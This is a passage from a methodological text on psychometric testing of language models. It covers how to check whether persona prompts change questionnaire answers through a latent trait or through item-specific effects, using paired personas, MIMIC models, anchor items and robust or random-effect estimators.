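For testing a manipulation of one model, background personas are the best of these options. They make the same model answer from different trait levels, so the test can check whether the manipulation changes the answers in the same way that differences between the described people do. The loadings still depend on which people the researcher describes. If every outgoing persona also loves sport, an item about energy will have a higher loading than it would in a more varied set. The personas should therefore vary in many respects, cover the trait levels that the manipulation will produce, and avoid the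 wording of the questionnaire and the manipulation. If a persona contained the word "talkative", for example, the loadings would partly reflect word-matching.

### Why human loadings are a poor substitute

Psychologists have published loadings for many questionnaires, and using these would save a lot of work. Borrowing them requires the loadings to be the same for people and for the model, which psychometricians call metric invariance. Sühr and colleagues explain in their 2026 position paper that metric invariance allows intercepts and residuals to differ. For a proportionality test, it would be enough for the model's loadings to equal the human ones multiplied by a common factor.

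The most relevant evidence is from an earlier paper by the same group, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023). They gave each of three language models 100 personas and had them answer the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 12 items for each of five broad traits. They first fitted one factor per trait, and then a factor model that divides each trait into three sub-scales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. The table shows the comparative fit index, averaged over the traits. A perfect fit is 1, and the usual threshold for an acceptable one is .95.

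| Respondents | One factor, items asked separately | One factor, items asked together | Three sub-scales, separately | Three sub-scales, together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | .47 | .49 | .46 | .61 |
| GPT-3.5 | .51 | .74 | .39 | .39 |
| GPT-4 | .74 | .78 | .50 | .55 |
| People | | .79 | | .90 |

None of the language models' answers fit acceptably. With one factor per trait, people's answers don't either, and GPT-4's fit is close to theirs. Using the sub-scales brings the human fit near the threshold but makes GPT-4's much worse. These are 2023 models, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. The results still show that a broad 12-item scale is a bad starting point for a one-factor test, whether the respondents are people or language models.

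Peereboom and colleagues found a failure that is even clearer but harder to interpret. They collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models, with two questionnaires in a single prompt and temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which made factor analysis impossible. For the HEXACO-60, a 60-item questionnaire about six traits, the standard factor model produced correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis found factors that made little sense, including one in each model that consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Fixing the temperature did not improve the factor structure.

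However, the respondents in that study were repeated samples of one prompt. The design didn't move the models to different trait levels, so the covariances could only come from the temperature settings and from earlier answers influencing later ones. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that, if a model is like an individual, its latent structure can't be estimated adequately this way. The result is a good reason to avoid repeated samples, but weak evidence about what background personas would show.

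*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared five Big Five questionnaires and gave the most suitable one to 244 language models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in total scores, and four of the five factors correlated at .92 or more, so they were practically one factor. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that instruction tuning shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. A general tendency to give desirable answers might also explain why the four factors were so highly correlated. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which analysed 56 models, also points to response bias and found that it doesn't vanish in more capable models.

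The three studies have different respondents, but none of them supports using human loadings for a language model. Suppose two items have human loadings of 0.6 each, while the model's own loadings are 0.9 and 0.3. A manipulation that only raises the trait by one unit shifts the items by 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing these shifts by the human loadings gives unequal ratios, 1.5 and 0.5, so the test would reject a correct hypothesis. The test could also accept a false one, because a model may have learned from text which statements people consider typical of extraverts, and change its answers to those statements most, one at a time.

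Loadings estimated from models' own answers can be stable even when the factor model describes the data badly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 direct statements about behaviours such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each of 25 models every item 30 times. Five factors emerged, and the loadings from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15, with a similarity of at least .957, where 1 means identical proportions. Both halves used the same 25 models, so the high similarity mostly rules out sampling noise between runs. The overall fit was still poor, with a comparative fit index of .528 for the strict factor model.

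Loadings also depend on how the prompt frames the respondent. Plisiecki and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with an instruction to answer as a typical human. Loadings tended to drop more for items where this instruction reduced disagreement between models, although the relationship was weak (rank correlation −.215). It is safer to estimate loadings using the same model, instructions and answer format as in the experiment, but without the manipulation.

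If the one-factor equation fits badly even in this control condition, a researcher can learn little about the manipulation from a failed proportionality test. The researcher can switch to a narrower scale, such as the four sociability items of the BFI-2, or select items that fit together. The researcher should then check the selected items on a fresh set of personas, since a search through enough items will find a few that fit by chance.

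### Running each persona in both conditions

A language model in a new call has no memory of its earlier answers, so the same background persona can answer every item once with the manipulation and once without. The difference between the two sets of answers is that persona's own shift. Repeating a questionnaire is more complicated with people, because they remember the first round.

Using the same personas in both conditions makes the estimates of the average shifts more precise. Suppose answers to an item have a variance of 1 in each condition and correlate at .8 between conditions. The variance of the paired difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. With different personas in the two conditions, the variance of the difference would be 2, so the unpaired design needs five times as many personas per condition for the same precision.

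The paired design also makes a second test possible. Let δₚ (delta) be the trait effect for persona p, meaning its trait level with the manipulation minus its trait level without it. If the manipulation acts only through the trait, subtracting the one-factor equation for the control condition from the equation for the manipulated condition gives

shiftᵢₚ = λᵢδₚ + (change in the residual of item i)

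Averaging over personas gives the proportionality rule from the previous section. Now take the covariance of the shifts of two items across personas. If the changes in the residuals are unrelated to one another and to δ, the shifts have only δ in common, and

Cov(shiftᵢ, shiftⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ × Var(δ)

Dividing the covariance of each pair of items by the product of their loadings must therefore give the same number for every pair. That number is the variance of the trait effect, so it can't be negative. Six items give 15 pairs and only one unknown variance, which leaves 14 independent ways for the data to contradict the hypothesis. An influence on a persona's answer to just one item, such as a biography that mentions dancing when the item is about parties, cancels out if it is the same in both conditions.

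This can expose item-specific effects that do not show up in the average shifts. Suppose the six items from the previous section, with loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, are used to test three manipulations whose average shifts equal the loadings. The first raises the trait by one unit on average, with a variance of 0.25 across personas. The second acts on each item separately, and its effects vary independently. The third has the same trait effect as the first, but also makes some personas agree more with every item and others less, with an average change of zero and a variance of 0.10.

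| Pair of items | Product of loadings | Covariance, trait only | Covariance, separate effects | Covariance, trait and agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 6 | −0.48 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.02 |

A test of average shifts can't distinguish these manipulations. In the trait-only column, every covariance is a quarter of the product of the loadings. In the last column, the ratio of covariance to that product ranges from 0.04 to 0.67. The reverse-keyed item is again the most informative.

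The zeros in the separate-effects column don't rule out a trait effect, because one that is the same for every persona would also produce them. Var(δ) would then be zero, and the covariance test could not detect the effect. Giving different personas different doses, such as several strengths of a steering vector, doesn't help because item-specific effects may also grow with the dose, which is the same reason it doesn't help T1. The test needs the trait effect to vary between personas at a fixed dose.

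A more serious problem arises when the manipulation overwrites the background persona. Suppose a strong prompt makes the model give one fixed answer to each item, regardless of persona. Each shift is then a constant minus the control answer, so the shifts have the same covariances as the control answers, λᵢλⱼ × Var(η). The data pass the covariance test perfectly, even if the fixed answers are absurd. Before trusting a pass, a researcher has to check that the personas still differ in the manipulated condition. Strong persona prompts could easily fail this check, which is another reason to use moderate ones.

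Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that experimental conditions often differ in length, wording or the position of information as well as in the intended treatment. The control prompt should therefore contain a neutral text of similar length and form where the treatment prompt has the manipulation.

Even a well-matched prompt may change more than intended. Lin describes an experiment where raising a product's price from $5 to $8 led the model to infer that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. Simulated demand at first rose with the price. Similarly, a model told that someone is outgoing may also infer that the person is young or cheerful. Background personas that state such facts limit these inferences, but Lin notes that facts in a prompt can become artificially salient. Measuring a few other traits alongside the target trait is an easy way to see what else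 the manipulation has changed.

### Asking the questions

If the model sees its earlier answers, an item-specific effect can spread. A prompt containing "talkative" might directly raise only the answer to "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", but the model may then make its later answers consistent with that one. All the extraversion answers would shift, as they would if the trait had changed. Asking each item in a separate call prevents this. Such spreading could explain why Sühr and colleagues found that the one-factor model fitted the answers of all three language models better when the items shared a context. For GPT-3.5, the index rose from .51 to .74.

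Sharing a context also makes the order of items matter. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 25 open-source models with over two million responses. The researchers put two questionnaires into 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. Most of their experiments used a temperature of 0, so the variation came mainly from the changes to the questionnaire. Reordering alone produced large changes, and even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on five-point scales.

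A standard deviation of 0.3 points is as large as many of the item-specific effects a researcher might look for, so a single fixed order is not enough. Averaging over 250 random orders reduces this noise to a standard error of about 0.02. It matters more if the manipulation changes the variability itself, as some personas did. Answers varied less when the model played a Buddhist monk and more when it played a person with schizophrenia. Such a change can violate measurement invariance even where the average shifts are proportional.

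Some plausible remedies made the answers less stable. Letting models reason before answering increased the variability in most cases. Showing them the conversation history made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent but the smaller ones much less so. Rewriting the items to suit language models didn't help. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour, which is a stronger claim than is needed to explain the data. For this experiment, it is enough to know that the answers depend on incidental features of the questionnaire, and to vary those features deliberately.

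Separate calls remove the effects of item order but not of wording. Tosato and colleagues found that paraphrasing significantly increased variability in the larger models they tested. With one wording per item, an accident of phrasing looks the same as an item-specific effect, so it is better to write several versions of each item and give the same versions in both conditions. It is also better to vary the order of the answer options and use the same orders in both conditions. Jung and colleagues found acceptable consistency across 17 models when they rephrased items or changed the final punctuation, but consistency dropped markedly when they reversed the options. Newer models may be less sensitive. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's scores changed relatively little under an alternative set of instructions,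 while some other models' scores changed more.

The temperature must be the same in both conditions. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) found that extraversion and neuroticism scores in particular can change with temperature. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, which hides some shifts and exaggerates others. Suppose the control probabilities are 60% for answer 3 and 40% for answer 4, and the manipulation reverses them. The expected answer rises only from 3.4 to 3.6, but the most likely answer jumps from 3 to 4. If the manipulation instead moved the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the expected answer would rise more, from 3.1 to 3.4, but the most likely answer would still be 3.

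The expected answer, or the sum of the options weighted by their probabilities, is a better measure. If a provider doesn't release the probabilities, the average of repeated samples estimates it. The expected answer and the sample average correlated at .999 in the seven models for which Contreras could compare them. Jung and colleagues prefer written answers to first-token probabilities, citing evidence that written answers are more reliable in multiple-choice tasks, so the agreement between the two methods is worth checking for each model. If the model reasons before answering, the final probabilities apply to only one line of reasoning, so repeated samples are necessary even when the probabilities are available.

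Each item needs a different random seed. Reusing one seed for every item can make the sampling noise favour the same answer option each time, which creates covariance between items even when no trait links them.

### Counting respondents and setting a tolerance

Asking each item a thousand times with one prompt gives a precise estimate for that prompt, but the answers don't count as a thousand participants. Lin lists treating them as separate participants among the common errors in such research, because it makes confidence intervals far too narrow. In the paired design, the number of respondents is the number of personas.

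Suppose the true shifts on an item have a variance of 0.25 across personas, and the sampling noise of a single answer has a variance of 0.3. With P personas and R samples per condition, the variance of the average shift is

0.25/P + 2 × 0.3/(P × R)

With 50 personas and 100 samples each, the standard error is 0.072. Treating the 5,000 pairs of answers as independent would give 0.013, less than a fifth of the correct value. With 500 personas and 10 samples each, the number of calls is the same but the standard error falls to 0.025. Adding personas therefore reduces the standard error much more than adding samples, provided that the personas are distinct, and a thousand biographies from one template may describe only a few dozen distinct people.

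Covariances require more personas than averages do. If the shifts have a variance of 0.5, then 200 personas give a standard error of 0.05 for an average shift and about 0.036 for a covariance. An error of 0.05 is small enough for most average shifts, but 0.036 is more than half the covariance of items 3 and 5 in the trait-only example, which is 0.06. With 1,000 personas, the standard error of that covariance falls to about 0.016.

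With samples this large, even trivial departures from proportionality become statistically significant, so the researcher should decide beforehand how large a deviation matters. An item's deviation is its observed shift minus its loading times the estimated trait effect. One way to choose a tolerance is to measure how much the shift changes when the item is reworded. If two paraphrases of the same statement typically differ by 0.1 points in their shifts, a deviation of 0.05 is too small to treat as an item-specific effect. The tolerance should also stay small relative to the predicted shifts, perhaps a fifth of their average. If paraphrases differ by more than this limit, the manipulation is probably acting on the wording, and a tolerance wide enough to cover the difference would hide the effect under investigation.

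If the tolerance is 0.12, a deviation of 0.05 with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09 is statistically significant but acceptable. An interval from 0.15 to 0.25 is a failure. An interval from −0.10 to 0.26 is inconclusive, and counting it as a pass because it includes zero would make it easier to pass with a small sample. The scale passes only if the intervals of all its items lie within the tolerance. The choice of anchor items affects the estimated trait effect and therefore every deviation, so the plan should also specify the anchors.

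Language model responses cost little to collect, so a researcher can easily try dozens of prompts and report only the one that worked. To avoid this, the researcher can develop the manipulation on pilot personas and test it on new ones. It is also better to test several wordings of the manipulation, because a result found with one wording may not hold for others, however many personas are tested.

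Running the whole procedure on a deliberately bad manipulation is a useful check. An instruction such as "Agree strongly with any statement about parties" targets specific items, so the test should reject the explanation that answers changed only through the trait. If it doesn't, a pass for the real manipulation is weak evidence that it works only through the trait.

### A design checklist

1. Write varied background personas that don't share the vocabulary of the questionnaire or the manipulation.
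2. Use pilot personas to choose a moderate manipulation, and look at the share of answers at the ends of the scale, as *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) does before interpreting correlations.
3. Estimate the loadings from the same model's control answers, and replace the scale if one factor fits them badly.
4. Fix the anchor items, the tolerance and the number of personas before the main run.
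5. Run new personas in both conditions with a matched control text, and ask each item in a separate call.
6. Vary paraphrases and the order of answer options in the same way in both conditions, and keep the temperature constant.
7. Test the average shifts and their covariances, and confirm that the personas still differ under the manipulation.
8. Run the deliberately item-specific manipulation through the same analysis.
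9. Report every item's loading, shift and confidence interval, with personas as the unit of analysis.

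## Estimating the trait effect and item-specific effects together

A failed proportionality test shows that a manipulation did more than change the trait, but not how much the trait changed. Estimating that takes a model in which the manipulation can affect answers both through the trait and directly on individual items. The usual choice is the MIMIC (multiple indicators, multiple causes) model.

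### The MIMIC equations

The statistician Karl Jöreskog and the economist Arthur Goldberger introduced the model in 1975, for an unobserved variable with several observed causes and several observed effects. In the 1980s Bengt Muthén extended it to items with only a few answer options. He added arrows from a background variable straight to single items, to find items that work differently in different groups. An experiment with one manipulation has a single observed cause, T, which is 1 in the manipulated condition and 0 in the control condition:

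η = γT + ζ

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + βᵢT + εᵢ

In the equation for the trait, γ (gamma) is the trait effect, and ζ (zeta) is the part of the respondent's trait level that doesn't come from the manipulation. This part comes mostly from the background persona. The equation for the answers is the one-factor equation with βᵢT added, where βᵢ (beta) is the item-specific effect on item i, also called the direct effect. The trait-only diagram sets every βᵢ to zero, and the items-only diagram sets γ to zero.

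Putting the equation for η into the equation for xᵢ and subtracting the control mean from the manipulated mean gives

shiftᵢ = λᵢγ + βᵢ

The proportionality rule is the special case in which every βᵢ is zero. Political scientists call this assumption the exclusion restriction, a term from instrumental variables. In *Causal Inference With Latent Outcomes*, Stoetzer, Zhou and Steenbergen (2025) stress that researchers should state and assess it before attributing an effect to a latent outcome.

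The MIMIC model estimates the trait effect in one step, directly from the answers. Many researchers instead compute a score for each respondent and then compare the average scores. These two-step estimates tended to be too small in the simulations of Stoetzer and colleagues, and Gilbert, in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, found the same for standardised effects. The estimates are too small because researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation of the scores, which includes measurement error. If 81% of the variance in an extraversion score reflects real differences between personas, the standardised effect is √0.81 = 0.9 times its true size. When a researcher compares two language models, the same prompt will therefore seem weaker in the model with noisier answers.

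In lavaan, a free package for the statistical language R, three lines describe the model for six items with direct effects on items 1 and 2:

```
trait =~ x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + x6
trait ~ treated
x1 + x2 ~ treated
```

By default, the package sets item 1's loading to 1. If the variance of ζ is set to 1 instead, γ is in standard deviations of the trait among control respondents. If every persona answers in both conditions, the data file has two rows per persona. A persona's two rows aren't independent, so the standard errors have to allow for clustering by persona.

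These equations assume that the manipulation does not change the loadings or the variances. *Causal Parameter Moderation* (2026) points out that a treatment can change those too.

### One unknown too many

The covariances between items within each condition determine the loadings. With six items, we then have to estimate seven numbers, γ and six βs, from six shifts. This is impossible because, for any number c, adding c to γ and subtracting λᵢc from each βᵢ leaves the model's predicted answers exactly the same. Using more personas would only make the estimates of the six shifts more precise.

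We can estimate the trait effect γ by choosing an anchor item a and assuming that the manipulation has no direct effect on it. Then γ = shiftₐ/λₐ, and the direct effect on any other item i is shiftᵢ − λᵢγ. An anchor with a high loading is better, because dividing by a low loading magnifies any error in the shift.

With a single anchor, the model fits any set of shifts perfectly, so its fit cannot be tested. Each additional anchor adds one testable requirement, because all the anchors must have the same ratio of shift to loading. The trait-only model treats all six items as anchors, so it has five requirements, the same number as T0.

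### Fitting, testing and refitting

The usual routine starts from the trait-only model and adds direct effects where the data call for them:

1. Fit the model with every βᵢ at zero and record γ.
2. For each item, test whether adding its direct effect improves the fit. Most software reports this as a "modification index".
3. Correct for the number of tests. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%, so the simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/6, or about 0.8%.
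4. Add the direct effect with the strongest evidence, refit the model, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining deviations are within the tolerance.
5. Compare the final γ with the one from step 1.

Adding direct effects one at a time is important. In the six-item example, manipulation B raised items 1 and 2 by 1.9 each and did not change the other four. If we assume for simplicity that the loadings are known and that all items have the same residual variance, the trait-only model gives γ = 1.21. When the routine tests a direct effect on one item, it uses the other five as anchors, even if some of them are faulty. The first round therefore gives direct effects of 1.25 on items 1 and 2, but also −0.84 on items 3 and 4, −0.52 on item 5 and 0.84 on item 6. With a few hundred personas, all six would be significant, although the manipulation changed only items 1 and 2.

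The evidence for a direct effect is strongest for items 1 and 2. Adding a direct effect on item 1 lowers γ to 0.81, and then adding one on item 2 lowers it to 0. The other four items now fit perfectly, so the routine stops at the correct answer.

The routine does much worse with manipulation C, which raised the trait by 0.6 and added 0.38 to every raw answer. The trait-only model gives γ = 0.99. Item 6, the reverse-keyed item, has by far the largest deviation, since the two effects nearly cancelled there. Adding a direct effect on item 6 raises γ to 1.16, further from the true value of 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.12, the routine then adds a direct effect on item 5 and stops at γ = 1.13, almost twice the true value. A researcher would probably conclude that the prompt had a large trait effect and that the questionnaire contained one faulty item. But item 6 had the same direct effect as every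 other item and was the only one that made the problem easy to see.

In an actual analysis, the researcher also has to estimate the loadings from the data. As with T0, it is safer to do this in the control condition. If the researcher then fixes the loadings at those estimates, the standard errors don't account for the uncertainty in the loadings.

Step 5 also has a technical problem. Halpin and Gilbert point out that there is no standard procedure for testing whether γ differs between the original and the final model. The two estimates are correlated because they come from the same answers, and fitting the models separately doesn't show how strongly. Resampling is a practical solution. The researcher draws a new sample from the existing personas with replacement, keeps each persona's answers together, reruns the whole routine, and records the change in γ. Repeating this a thousand times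 shows how much the change varies and whether the routine keeps selecting different items, with no further calls to the language model.

### The same shifts with different anchors

The routine's answer for manipulation B depends on which items end up as anchors. The table shows the direct effects under two choices.

| Item | Loading | Shift | Direct effect if items 3 to 6 are anchors | Direct effect if items 1 and 2 are anchors |
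| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.425 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1.425 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 6 (reverse-keyed) | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.425 |
| Trait effect (γ) | | | 0 | 2.375 |

If items 3 to 6 are the anchors, the estimates show that the prompt left the trait unchanged and directly raised the answers to items 1 and 2. If items 1 and 2 are the anchors, they show that the prompt raised the trait by well over two standard deviations, while item-specific effects cancelled the effect of that increase on the other four answers. Both explanations reproduce the data exactly. Checking whether the anchors agree with each other doesn't help us choose an explanation, because items 3 to 6 all have a ratio of 0 and items 1 and 2 both have a ratio of 2.375.

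Exact cancellation on four items is hard to believe, but real results are seldom so clear. Suppose three items have a ratio of 1 and three have a ratio of 0.3. The trait may have risen by 1 while item-specific effects lowered the second three, or it may have risen by 0.3 while item-specific effects raised the first three. Neither explanation is simpler, because each requires item-specific effects on three items.

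Such problems are common in ordinary testing. Halpin and Gilbert cite research in which the choice of anchors reversed the sign of the estimated group difference. They also cite studies in which item-by-item methods failed badly when more than 20% of the items had direct effects in the same direction. Personality scales are often short enough for one or two items to exceed that share, since one item on a four-item scale is 25%.

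### Choosing anchor items for a prompt

The wording of the persona prompt is a better basis for choosing anchors than the shifts are. If the prompt contains "talkative", the items about talking are poor candidates. Better anchors share no words or near-synonyms with the prompt, load highly on the trait in the control condition, and have control means near the middle of the scale. The researcher should choose them before the main run, because anchors picked for having similar ratios will agree by construction. Without pilot data, the researcher can choose the anchors with half of the personas and estimate γ with the other half.

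Researchers can also test the suspicion about a particular word by changing the prompt. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, do something related for groups of people. One of their examples is a question about basketball from the SAT, an American admissions test, which about 27% more male than female test-takers answered correctly. Nobody can assign sex in an experiment, so they replace it with components that someone could change, such as exposure to sport. A prompt is much easier to separate into components, because we can delete "talkative" and run the rest. If the word works through the trait, deleting it should shrink every item's shift in proportion to that item's loading. If only the shifts on items about talking change, the word probably acts on those items directly, and they shouldn't be anchors.

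Even carefully chosen anchors can be wrong, so γ is worth reporting under several defensible sets. The choice hardly matters if the estimates range from 0.9 to 1.1, but if they range from 0 to 2.4, the experiment hasn't measured the trait effect, even if the standard error under each set is small.

### An estimate that tolerates a minority of affected items

Another approach is to assume that most items are sound without specifying which ones. Halpin and Gilbert compare two ways of combining the items' ratios of shift to loading. The naive estimate is the plain average of the ratios, and the robust estimate is a weighted average that ignores outliers. They use a logistic model for right and wrong answers, where the shift is the change in an item's intercept, but the logic is the same.

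A computer finds the robust estimate by repeated adjustment. It starts from a provisional value and gives each item a weight of

(1 − (u/k)²)²

where u is the distance between the item's ratio and the provisional value, and k is a cut-off, about two standard errors of that ratio. An item exactly at the provisional value has a weight of 1, an item halfway to the cut-off has a weight of 0.56, and anything beyond the cut-off has a weight of zero. The weighted average becomes the new provisional value, and the process repeats until the value settles.

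Halpin and Gilbert prove that in large samples this estimate converges on the most common ratio, so it is correct whenever fewer than half of the items have direct effects. If the affected items all have different ratios, two unaffected items are enough in theory, but the sample must be large enough to show that only those two have the same ratio.

In their simulations, with 16 items and 500 respondents per group, the robust estimate was much less biased than the naive one when fewer than half the items were affected. When exactly half were affected, the estimates split into two clusters. When more than half were affected, the robust estimate tended towards the value for the affected items.

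The median ratio is a stand-in simple enough to calculate by hand. This table compares it with other estimates for the three manipulations in the six-item example.

| Estimate of the trait effect | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Change in total score divided by the sum of the loadings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average ratio | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Trait-only MIMIC model | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
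| MIMIC model after adding direct effects | 1.00 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Median ratio | 1.00 | 0 | 1.15 |

The median recovers the trait effect exactly for manipulation B, which affects only two of the six items. For manipulation C it gives 1.15, which is worse than the naive estimates. The added agreement has pushed five ratios above 0.6 and the sixth far below it, so there is no majority of correct ratios to determine the median. Halpin and Gilbert's estimator also fails, since no item has the correct ratio. This is a serious limitation for language models, because a prompt could easily make a model agree more or give more socially desirable answers on almost every item at once.

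Halpin and Gilbert also test the difference between the naive and the robust estimate by dividing it by its standard error, which they can calculate because both estimates come from the same fitted model. A significant difference means that direct effects have distorted the naive estimate. It doesn't show whether the naive estimate is too high or too low, unless we assume that fewer than half of the items are affected.

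A non-significant difference isn't evidence for the trait-only diagram. If a prompt directly raises one item by 0.4 and lowers another with the same loading by 0.4, the average ratio doesn't change, so both estimates are correct and the test passes even though the manipulation doesn't work only through the trait. That suits someone evaluating a school programme, where only the average matters. Someone asking whether a manipulation works only through a trait still has to test the items for proportionality.

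In the re-analysis of 34 datasets from 22 school trials, with about 225,000 respondents and 784 items, the naive and robust estimates differed significantly in 8 datasets, 3 of which came from one study. The robust estimate left out at least a tenth of the items in 13 datasets and none in 11. It tended to leave out more items where the naive effect was larger (r = .63), which suggests that some of the largest effects are large partly because of a few items.

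It is less clear how much item-specific effects explain the larger effects on tests that researchers write themselves. In those datasets, effects were 0.30 standard deviations larger on such tests, and the gap fell to 0.16 after Halpin and Gilbert adjusted for the difference between the two estimates. But that difference is calculated from the naive estimate, which is also the quantity they were trying to predict, so part of the reduction may be arithmetic. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used 54 outcome measures from 32 trials and adjusted for the spread of the item effects instead, and the gap fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. Item-specific effects therefore seem to explain some of the gap, but possibly not much of it.

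### Giving each item a random effect

A third approach doesn't try to decide which items are affected. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, treat the items as a sample from a larger pool and estimate how much the effect varies across that pool. For respondent p and a yes-or-no item i, the model is

logit P(xᵢₚ = 1) = ηₚ + bᵢ + uᵢTₚ

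ηₚ = γTₚ + ζₚ

uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a positive answer, and bᵢ is how readily people answer item i positively. The random effect uᵢ is the difference between the manipulation's effect on item i and its average effect. The model lets uᵢ correlate with bᵢ, in case the manipulation has a larger effect on items with a higher bᵢ. The model needs no anchors because it replaces the separate βs with one number, σ, the standard deviation of the item effects. If σ is zero, the manipulation affects all items equally.

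The model avoids anchors by assuming that the item effects average zero, so anything that raises all the items becomes part of γ. In manipulation C, the reverse-scored answers rise by 0.63 on average, with 0.38 due to the trait and 0.25 due to the tendency to agree. In a linear version of the model, γ would include all 0.63. It is therefore safer to read γ in this model as an average effect on the items than as a trait effect.

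The model also assumes equal loadings. Manipulation A works only through the trait, but its shifts after reverse scoring range from 0.4 to 0.8 because the loadings differ. A model with equal loadings would count this spread as variation in item effects. The standard deviation of the shifts is 0.15, compared with 0.98 for manipulation B and 0.33 for manipulation C. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged the problem and refitted their data with unequal loadings. The two sets of σ estimates correlated at .92, and most were larger with unequal loadings, so the problem doesn't explain their results. A study of personality items should use the version with unequal loadings from the start.

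Variation in item effects is common. Halpin and Gilbert report that an earlier version of this analysis, covering 46 randomised trials in education, economics and health, found statistically significant variation in 46 of 73 outcome measures. In *Heterogeneity of item-treatment interactions masks complexity and generalizability in randomized controlled trials*, Ahmed, Bertling and colleagues examined 15 trials in low- and middle-income countries. In the most extreme case, a single item produced nearly 40% of the estimated effect. The designers of these trials mostly wanted to improve a general skill or condition, whereas persona prompts often use the vocabulary of the questionnaire, so they probably have item-specific effects at least as often.

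One exception is a trial of face masks in Bangladesh, where the effects on different COVID-19 symptoms were nearly uniform. Gilbert and colleagues think this is plausible because masks make infection less likely, and infection is the common cause of the symptoms. This is about as close to the trait-only diagram as real data get. At the other extreme, in a vocabulary test for American schoolchildren, the effect on the word "settle" was over 3 standard deviations, when the average was about 0.5. According to Gilbert and Soland, the lessons hadn't directly taught "settle", so someone choosing anchors by checking the lesson plans would have thought it was safe.

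### Precision and new items

Variation between items makes the average effect less certain. If V is the squared standard error from a model with a constant effect, and the scale has I items, the standard error becomes

√(V + σ²/I)

Adding respondents reduces V but not σ²/I. In *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with the Explanatory Item Response Model*, Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix (2023) simulated 500 respondents answering 20 items. They found that ignoring the variation hardly affected the estimated average but made its standard error too small, which led to too many false positives. Of Ahmed and colleagues' trials with significant effects, 41% could have had no effect once the analysis allowed for this uncertainty.

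The larger standard error is only appropriate if the conclusion concerns items beyond those in the questionnaire. Someone who only wants to know how a prompt changes the answers to these particular 20 items can leave σ²/I out. But a claim about a trait is also a claim about other items that measure it. For a single new item, the range of plausible effects is

γ ± 1.96 × √(V + σ²/I + σ²)

Suppose a prompt raises the answers to 20 extraversion items by 0.6 on average, with a standard error of 0.05 before allowing for variation between items, and σ is 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from 0.44 to 0.76. The interval for the effect on one new item runs from −0.01 to 1.21. We can be confident that the prompt raises answers to extraversion items in general, but it might not raise the answer to a particular new item.

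Gilbert and colleagues recommend at least 500 respondents and 20 items. Background personas can supply the respondents, but most short personality scales have far too few items. A four-item scale can't give a useful estimate of σ. The 300-item questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used has 60 items per trait, which is enough, but such broad scales are less likely to have a single factor.

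With enough items, researchers can also use the model to test an explanation for why the effect varies between items. In the reading trial that Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix analysed, 7,797 pupils answered questions about three passages. The researchers expected the largest effect on a passage about a mission to Mars, because the treated pupils had had a lesson about a mission to the Moon. Allowing the effect to differ between passages accounted for about 90% of the variation between items. In a persona experiment, the researcher can mark each item that shares a word or close synonym with the prompt and estimate a separate average effect for those items. If they shift by more than their loadings predict and the remaining variation is small, word-matching is a good explanation. The researcher should mark the items before seeing the shifts, because it is easy to find an explanation for almost any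 pattern afterwards.

Item effects can also make a prompt seem to affect some personas more than others. Suppose a prompt makes a model agree more with mild statements, such as enjoying company now and then, but has no effect on stronger ones. Extraverted personas already agree with the mild statements, so the prompt mostly raises the totals of introverted personas. The effect depends on the item, but the totals make it look stronger for introverts. Gilbert and colleagues show that total scores can't distinguish these possibilities, but a model of the individual answers can if it allows for both. The covariance test for paired personas relies on real variation in the trait effect, so it is worth checking whether item effects explain the apparent variation before interpreting the result.

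### Schooling and intelligence

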